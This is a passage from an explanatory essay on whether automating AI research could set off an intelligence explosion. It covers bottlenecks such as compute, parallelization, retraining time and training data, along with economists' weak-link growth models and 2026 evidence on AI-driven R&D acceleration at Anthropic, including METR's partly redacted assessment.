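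For weaker agents, compute may not be the main limit. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the faster chips brought no consistent improvement. The agent designed poor experiments, which better hardware couldn't fix. Agents that design good experiments might well run short of chips, so this result is weak evidence about a fully automated laboratory.

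### Work that can't all happen at once

More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it doesn't necessarily make any one of them finish sooner, because some training calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Many discoveries also build on previous discoveries, so researchers can't look for all of them at the same time.

The models in earlier sections mostly ignore the time needed for research steps that must happen in sequence. In Jones's equation, a laboratory can reach any rate of progress by adding enough researchers, even if many of them duplicate one another's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers that implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would need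 several rounds of designing, building and testing. Trying every possibility at once would be infeasible, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be on or off, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that research also needs "parallelization technology", the means of dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together. Accurate simulators and software for managing teams of AI agents are examples. The scarcer of the two, researchers or this technology, limits progress at any moment. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the technology improves:

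- If it improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard models still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and read one another's records without years of training, so automation might bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. AI systems are currently less varied than human teams, though developers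 could probably change that.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The argument mainly undermines predictions of when the explosion would happen, and it shows that a measured r above 1 doesn't guarantee one. Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves.

### Training each new model from scratch

The longest of these waits is for training a leading model, which can take three months or more. At that pace, the software loop can complete only about four turns a year, and by Ord's theorem a singularity would require the turns to keep getting shorter.

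Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a laboratory could use some of its software progress to shorten training runs. If the laboratory can train an equally capable model with half as much compute as before, it can either train that model in half the time or train a more capable one in the same time.

Retraining slows acceleration fairly little if the acceleration is gradual. Forethought estimates that, ignoring retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double a sixth time to halve the length of a training run, so acceleration would take about 20 percent longer. In the growth equation, p falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1. Retraining has a larger effect in a very fast explosion. If the pace would otherwise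 have doubled with every doubling of software, it would take two doublings with retraining.

This calculation assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research, progress is already ten times as fast as today, and a training run still takes 100 days. In a typical case, capabilities reach infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. Shortening the first run to 30 days reduces the 16 months to 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than 10 months is unlikely if training runs still take three months when it begins.

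Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. They can train it further, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run. Forethought describes its note as rough and leaves these shortcuts out of its estimate of the delay. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much these shortcuts can achieve. The wait for training is therefore a good argument against an explosion that lasts only days or weeks, but a weak one against an explosion that lasts a year or two.

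### When the training data run out

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 this supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are.

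In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved the shortage of training data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results. The model can thus generate its own training data without a person demonstrating the answer. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version is faster.

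Biology is harder, because a computer can't check most claims about living things. Someone has to do an experiment, which may take weeks and give an unclear result. The same problem probably affects any skill that people judge by its effects in the world, such as running a company. A shortage of data might therefore lead to the kind of narrow explosion described earlier rather than stop the software loop.

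Data could also limit AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues consider the gains from filtering internet text a one-time boost. Data for later stages of training may be easier to increase, particularly if AI systems can help design the tasks that models learn from. Another study they cite concludes instead that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, in which case data are unlikely to become a bottleneck.

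### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of historical records will add little, and that researchers should run experiments designed for these questions. They propose three:

- Measure how much software progress comes from better data, using controlled comparisons in which researchers choose the algorithms and the training data themselves.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find.
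- Take methods that work in small training runs and test how well they work in large ones.

The second experiment would show how much a shortage of compute slows research. Estimating σ would also require varying the amount of labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of both, or save money by running the experiment with AI agents instead of human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the staff alone would add almost nothing, that would suggest compute is the bottleneck. However, managers know only about conditions close to today's, not about a workforce a thousand times larger.

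Trammell's proposal comes closer to those conditions. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Running the test again as coordination software improves would show how quickly that limit changes. The fixed period helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

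Ho and Whitfill's third experiment is the most directly relevant to the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ, but it is the hardest to run. Testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one of them, so only a few companies could do it.

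## Economists on tasks that resist automation

Even if AI research overcomes all of these limits, the economy could grow far more slowly than AI improves. Most products take many kinds of work, and AI may be able to do only some of them. A drug company could run a million excellent AI chemists and still have to wait for clinical trials. Economists call a task like this a weak link, because production can't do without it and it limits total output however well the other tasks go.

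### What infinite software would be worth

The usual formula for output, Y, has the same form as the earlier one for research labour and compute, but with many tasks as inputs:

Y = (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, α_i is its weight, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, a shortage of any one task caps output, just as a shortage of compute capped research.

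The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, because both exponents are then −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ α_i/Y_i. If today's amounts are all set to 1, each weight is the task's share of the economy. Suppose AI makes tasks with a combined share s free and unlimited. Their terms drop to zero, 1/Y falls from 1 to 1 − s, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output doubles if those tasks make up half of the economy and rises tenfold if they make up nine tenths.

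Charles Jones, whose equation for research appeared earlier, applies this to software. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, told a Stanford audience, infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer. For other values of σ, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)):

| What becomes free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
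| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The second row comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I* by Jones and Tonetti (2026). They guess that about half of what workers earn is for tasks that can be done remotely at a computer. At their preferred σ of 0.3, an unlimited supply of all that work would raise output by less than a fifth.

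The table is somewhat too pessimistic because it leaves out the people who used to do the tasks that became free. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the factor at σ = 0.5 would be squared. The gain would then be 4 percent for software, which is still small, but a hundredfold for nine tenths of the economy. The 2 percent share for software is also based only on what software does today. A program that could drive trucks or manage a hospital ward would take over tasks that now count as transport or health care, so software's share would be much larger.

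Weak links make losses much bigger than gains. The business adviser Mark Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two figures from Jones and Tonetti's work. If productivity rises tenfold in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, output rises by less than 1 percent. If it falls tenfold in the same tasks, output immediately falls by 68 percent. (The formula gives 68 percent when σ is 0.2.) Neely gives the example of a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas, which led to a halt in flights across the United States in November 2026. Jones concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link. People find ways around a broken link when they have time, so a sudden failure probably overstates how much tasks depend on each other in the long run.

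### From string quartets to computers

The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more than one did then. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay or few people would become musicians, so concerts get steadily more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people keep wanting both, their spending shifts towards activities where productivity grows slowly, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate in those activities.

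Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the idea into the debate about AI in 2017. In their model, the share of income that goes to machines rises with each newly automated task and falls as the tasks machines already do become cheaper. These effects can cancel out, so an economy can automate for a century while growth and the machines' share of income stay steady. Economists use the model to explain why growth might stay ordinary, but the three also found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research.

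Whether σ is below 1 matters a great deal, but nobody can observe it directly. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. These give elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because the studies include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. They also look at spending on computers. A chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to information technology rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. However, the figures come from 2024 statistics, so they miss most of the boom in data centres.

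### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

Companies hand a task to machines when the machines become as cheap as people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving quickly while people hardly improve.

To estimate that gain, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, but no such statistics exist. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used OpenAI's Deep Research instead. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle, then estimated how far companies had automated each one at different dates. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7 percent of the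 tasks that people still did.

That modest rate is enough to explain nearly all the growth in labour productivity. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer of them, so each remaining weak link gets more labour. In the model, this raises labour productivity by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, that is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year, close to the measured rate of 2.3 percent, which already excludes the effect of more education. This leaves almost no growth to attribute to people getting better at particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest imagining a graduate of 1950 and one of today writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer, and they doubt that today's graduate would do much better.

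If people barely became more productive, machines must have improved. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Machines would have kept getting better at a fixed set of tasks while the remaining tasks held output back.

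These results all depend on the chatbot's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1, which removes most of the case that automation drove past growth. An error that large is quite possible, since it is hard for anyone to estimate what fraction of "management of the factory" was automatic in 1957.

### Two simulated futures

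Jones and Tonetti then built a model of the future with a feedback loop much like those in earlier sections. Research produces ideas, which improve machines. The machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with machines improving at two different speeds.

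In the first version, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950, so AI continues past automation. Growth speeds up, but in the March 2026 draft it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. The results for the next 75 years look the same whether people eventually automate every task or 3 percent of tasks always need a person.

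In the second version, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their tasks.

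As in Burtsev's and Davidson's models, which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether a single number exceeds 1. In the first version it is 0.95, just short of an explosion. The growth rate would eventually approach 19 percent a year, but so slowly that nobody alive today would see it. In the second version the number is 2.06, but output still takes about 40 years to explode because machines must first take over nearly all the remaining weak links.

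The figures changed between drafts, as Jones and Tonetti warned on the title page in January that they would. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the early draft, in which income was 19 percent higher by 2060. That figure fell to 13 percent in March and was 15 percent in the slides Jones showed in May. For the fast version, the 2040 growth rate rose from 9.6 percent in March to 13 percent in May. The share of past growth attributed to automation also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, puts it at about half, compared with 87 percent in March. Jones and Tonetti published the latest version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. In all the 2026 drafts, growth accelerates and weak links make the acceleration slow, but a reader shouldn't take much more than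 that from them.

Neither simulation is a forecast. The first assumes that AI is no different from the tractor or the spreadsheet. The second begins with growth at twice its actual rate, so it already describes an economy other than ours. Jones himself thinks AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. (Since 30 June 2026, Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay version of his talk.)

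### Nordhaus's tests and Acemoglu's estimate

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether economic data showed signs that cheap computing was about to make growth explode. He argued that this would require information to replace other inputs easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. In that case, productivity growth should accelerate, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Five of his seven tests came out negative. The other two were positive, but the trends were so slow that they pointed to a singularity around the end of this century at the earliest.

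Newer figures for his tests are still mixed. Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share of private business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as an approaching singularity would require, but the share going to computers fell when it should have risen. The evidence on productivity is disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and attributes some of it to AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI data centres could account for the strong GDP figures, and mentions that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far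 and that the recent improvement probably has older causes.

Such tests may also give very little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for stagnation look the same for 75 years.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 percent, and got a gain in total factor productivity of roughly 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that some of his inputs were too low, and estimated 0.7 points a year.

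The dispute over inputs changed the estimate by a factor of ten. Acemoglu's share of tasks reflected what chatbots could do in 2023, before AI agents could carry out long projects. His method also counts only what companies save on existing tasks. His estimate is a reasonable one of how the AI of 2023 would affect costs, but we can't use it to judge whether an intelligence explosion would raise growth, because it leaves out AI that speeds up research or helps to build better AI.

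Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and accept that standard theory allows output to double every year. But for the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline than growth above 10 percent. Even at 4.7 percent, income would double in 15 years, which would be an enormous change.

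Double-digit growth, in their view, needs several things to happen together:

- AI has to spread quickly through the whole economy and automate research as well.
- People must keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, even as these get cheaper.
- Someone has to be able to buy the output, and companies have to invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value.

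The condition about spending is Baumol's point again. If AI makes legal advice nearly free, people may buy somewhat more of it and spend the rest of their money on houses or on care for their parents, where growth is slower. Moll has backed the conclusion with a bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

### Where the extra code and the extra ideas go

Software and science were among the first fields to use AI heavily, and work already seems to be piling up in both. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match either.

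The formula for σ = 0.5 can reproduce this pattern. If writing code is about 36 percent of the work of releasing a program, 2.8 times as much code yields 1.3 times as many releases, and even unlimited code would yield only about 1.6 times as many. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. Other explanations are possible. Some of the extra code may have improved existing programs without leading to a new release, and companies may not yet have reorganised around the new tools. Still, an estimate of AI's effect on releases based only on the amount of code would be far too high.

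Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. Yet about 41 percent reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to testing them. These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses isn't bad in itself, since a laboratory can choose the most promising ones to test. But the finding fits the weak-link model, in which making one step much easier leaves the next step to limit the overall pace.

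Both studies describe a period when people used AI as a tool and still did the slow steps themselves, so they are weak evidence about what happens once AI does those steps too.

### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to an AI growth boom in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and complained that many came without numbers. An objector who points to a bottleneck should say how narrow it is. By the formula for σ = 0.5, automating nine tenths of the economy raises output tenfold. Growth then averages 4.7 percent a year if the automation takes 50 years, and 26 percent if it takes ten. Weak links limit how high output can go with a given set of automated tasks, but they don't determine how quickly it gets there.

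Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but they didn't think high confidence in a boom was justified either. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would limit production. *GATE* (2025) describes a later attempt to quantify such questions, using a simulation in which users choose their own assumptions about AI, research and investment. In the simulation, expanding computing power or other capital too quickly costs extra.

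The most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whose condition for explosive growth appeared in the section on chips. They found that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's own equations, as long as capital's share of income stays stable, income per person grows at about the automation rate (the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year) divided by 1 − σ, plus a little for people's own improvement. With σ at 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent gives growth of 2.4 percent a year. Growth of about 24 percent would require an automation rate of 17 percent, ten times the historical rate. At that rate, the share of tasks done by people would fall in ten years from 19 percent, Jones and Tonetti's figure for 2023, to 3 percent.

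In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) gives reasons to expect a faster rate than the model allows. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his points apply to the later ones. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machines in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because that is most profitable. A single stock also can't represent AI that improves AI, because an advance in machine learning counts the same as an advance in packaging. Finally, the model's research settings come from decades in which people did the thinking. If AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow more slowly than before.

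Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI rather than with the human population. He points out that machines and people do each task separately in the model. But if AI also helps a nurse or an electrician work faster, it strengthens the weak links before it replaces anyone. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

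Companies have always had an incentive to aim research at bottlenecks. It was as strong in 1970 as it is now, so the historical rate of 1.7 percent already includes its effect. The case for a faster rate therefore depends on AI making the hard tasks easier to automate than they used to be. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could happen. In its model, machines learn a task from data they collect by doing it. When tasks are complements, companies put more of their capital into the tasks with little data, because those weak links hold back the rest. The machines there then gather data and catch up, until machines can do every task. This result is theoretical and doesn't include an estimate of how many years the catching up would take.

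In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones's framework but disputes the dates. He or she expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. The post predicts robots with roughly human ability at general labour by about 2030, and interprets Jones's slower settings as putting them in the 2040s or later. Once robots can do the remaining human tasks, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Other weak links, such as energy, would remain, but people's slow improvement would no longer limit growth.

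The two sides mostly agree about the equations. Both accept that unlimited software alone would do little for output, and that growth could explode if machines did everything. They disagree about how quickly the last fifth of tasks will be automated, and whether some of them ever will be. Jones and Tonetti list work that they think people will still do for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, and negotiating a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth.

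Past automation favours the slower view, because growth has stayed near 2 percent a year since 1950 despite the arrival of computers and the internet. Jones adds the example of self-driving cars, which finished a desert race in 2005 and were still spreading slowly more than twenty years later. The best counterargument is that earlier machines had to learn each task separately, while today's AI carries over much of what it learns from one task to the next. That is true of work at a computer, but there is far less evidence for it in work such as teaching kindergarten or renovating houses, and the disagreement about growth will probably be settled by how well AI does that kind of work.

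## How strong the feedback is so far

AI research is mostly work at a computer, and in 2026 the companies that do it began to publish figures on how much of it AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June, gives the most detail. By then AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code. Approved code per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

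### Experiments and judgement

The evidence is strongest for experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These comparisons between models, and with people, are fair, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result is no reason to expect a 52-fold gain in real training.

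Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The expected results ranged from the performance of the weak model alone to that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between them in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

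To test judgement, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed models only the earlier work and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. In 129 such moments, suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were rated better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well rather than badly, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. The test is decent evidence that models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

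Chan and colleagues cite a later figure from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They also quote a less specific account from OpenAI, which says that people use AI in "practically all parts of the company" and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

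AI's share of the work rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, which is very fast, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest as before, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because people there can't review code as fast as AI writes it, and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue.

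### Why the fourfold figure is doubtful

The most quoted estimate of the overall gain comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the developers afterwards estimated that AI had shortened their work by 20 percent, when it had lengthened it by 19 percent. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement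 is still a good reason to distrust polls about how much AI helps.

Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and pointed out that people with AI take on extra tasks that wouldn't have been worth doing before, because AI does them quickly. Finishing such tasks ten times as fast doesn't make a worker ten times as useful. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

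According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a true fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely for the models of the time.

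METR (2026) calculated that the eightfold rise in code would correspond to only about 2.3 to 2.7 times the output per researcher if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Even that estimate could be too high if AI uses more lines to do the same job, or if researchers now produce code that adds little to their research.

### The 15 percent test

To work out how large the gain would have to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), developed by Epoch AI. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. Statistical software uses the models' results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, much as Elo ratings are calculated from the results of chess games. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, and harder benchmarks can extend the scale when models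 have mastered the old ones.

Their calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that the returns to research, r, are 1, so that twice as much research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.
2. In Epoch AI's data, a model trained with e times as much compute (about 2.7 times) scores about 6.5 points higher. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points.
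3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The feedback would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of roughly twelvefold. (The fourfold figure was for Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8,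 so the match is only approximate.)

At 9 percent per point, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by a little under 50 percent, or 0.56 of a doubling. In Burtsev's terms, the reproduction number is 0.56, so the feedback is substantial but each round is weaker than the last.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 9 percent a point would be just enough for progress to sustain itself, and some of the estimates of r discussed earlier are above 1.8. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies only to people's work. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4 percent a point. Then r would have to be about 3.6, which is higher than any of the values calculated earlier from the published rates of algorithmic progress. So the calculation is a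 fairly good argument that the feedback was still too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, though, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An early model that could barely write a paragraph was no help to a researcher, even if it was much better than the one before. The gain per point could therefore average 9 percent over 2025 and 2026 while being much higher for the latest points.

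### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has made the closest outside study of a company's pace. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the company's models. (Cunningham works at METR too, so the calibration and this study are not entirely separate efforts.)

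thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of what it could see. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few things that it considered too sensitive.

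The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. The method fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then compares the slopes. METR chose October 2025. Since then, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two.

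METR concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models affect the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document, which left out the newest models, had put the acceleration at 1.7. People who see only public products may therefore underestimate the recent pace.

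Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like acceleration.

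In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence. They also don't show that each index point has become more valuable, because the models' scores rose at the same time. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the recent pace on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, which would be about 17 points between March and October. If the productivity gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold over those 17 points, it grew by about 7 percent a point, less than half of what the 15 percent test requires. The jump from 4 to 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, though the two polls and the two indexes differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

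### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on something it could not show.

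Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

The reason is plausible, but it means outsiders have to trust METR on much of the evidence beyond the benchmark trend. They can examine the trend, but it is the part most open to other explanations. METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

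### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

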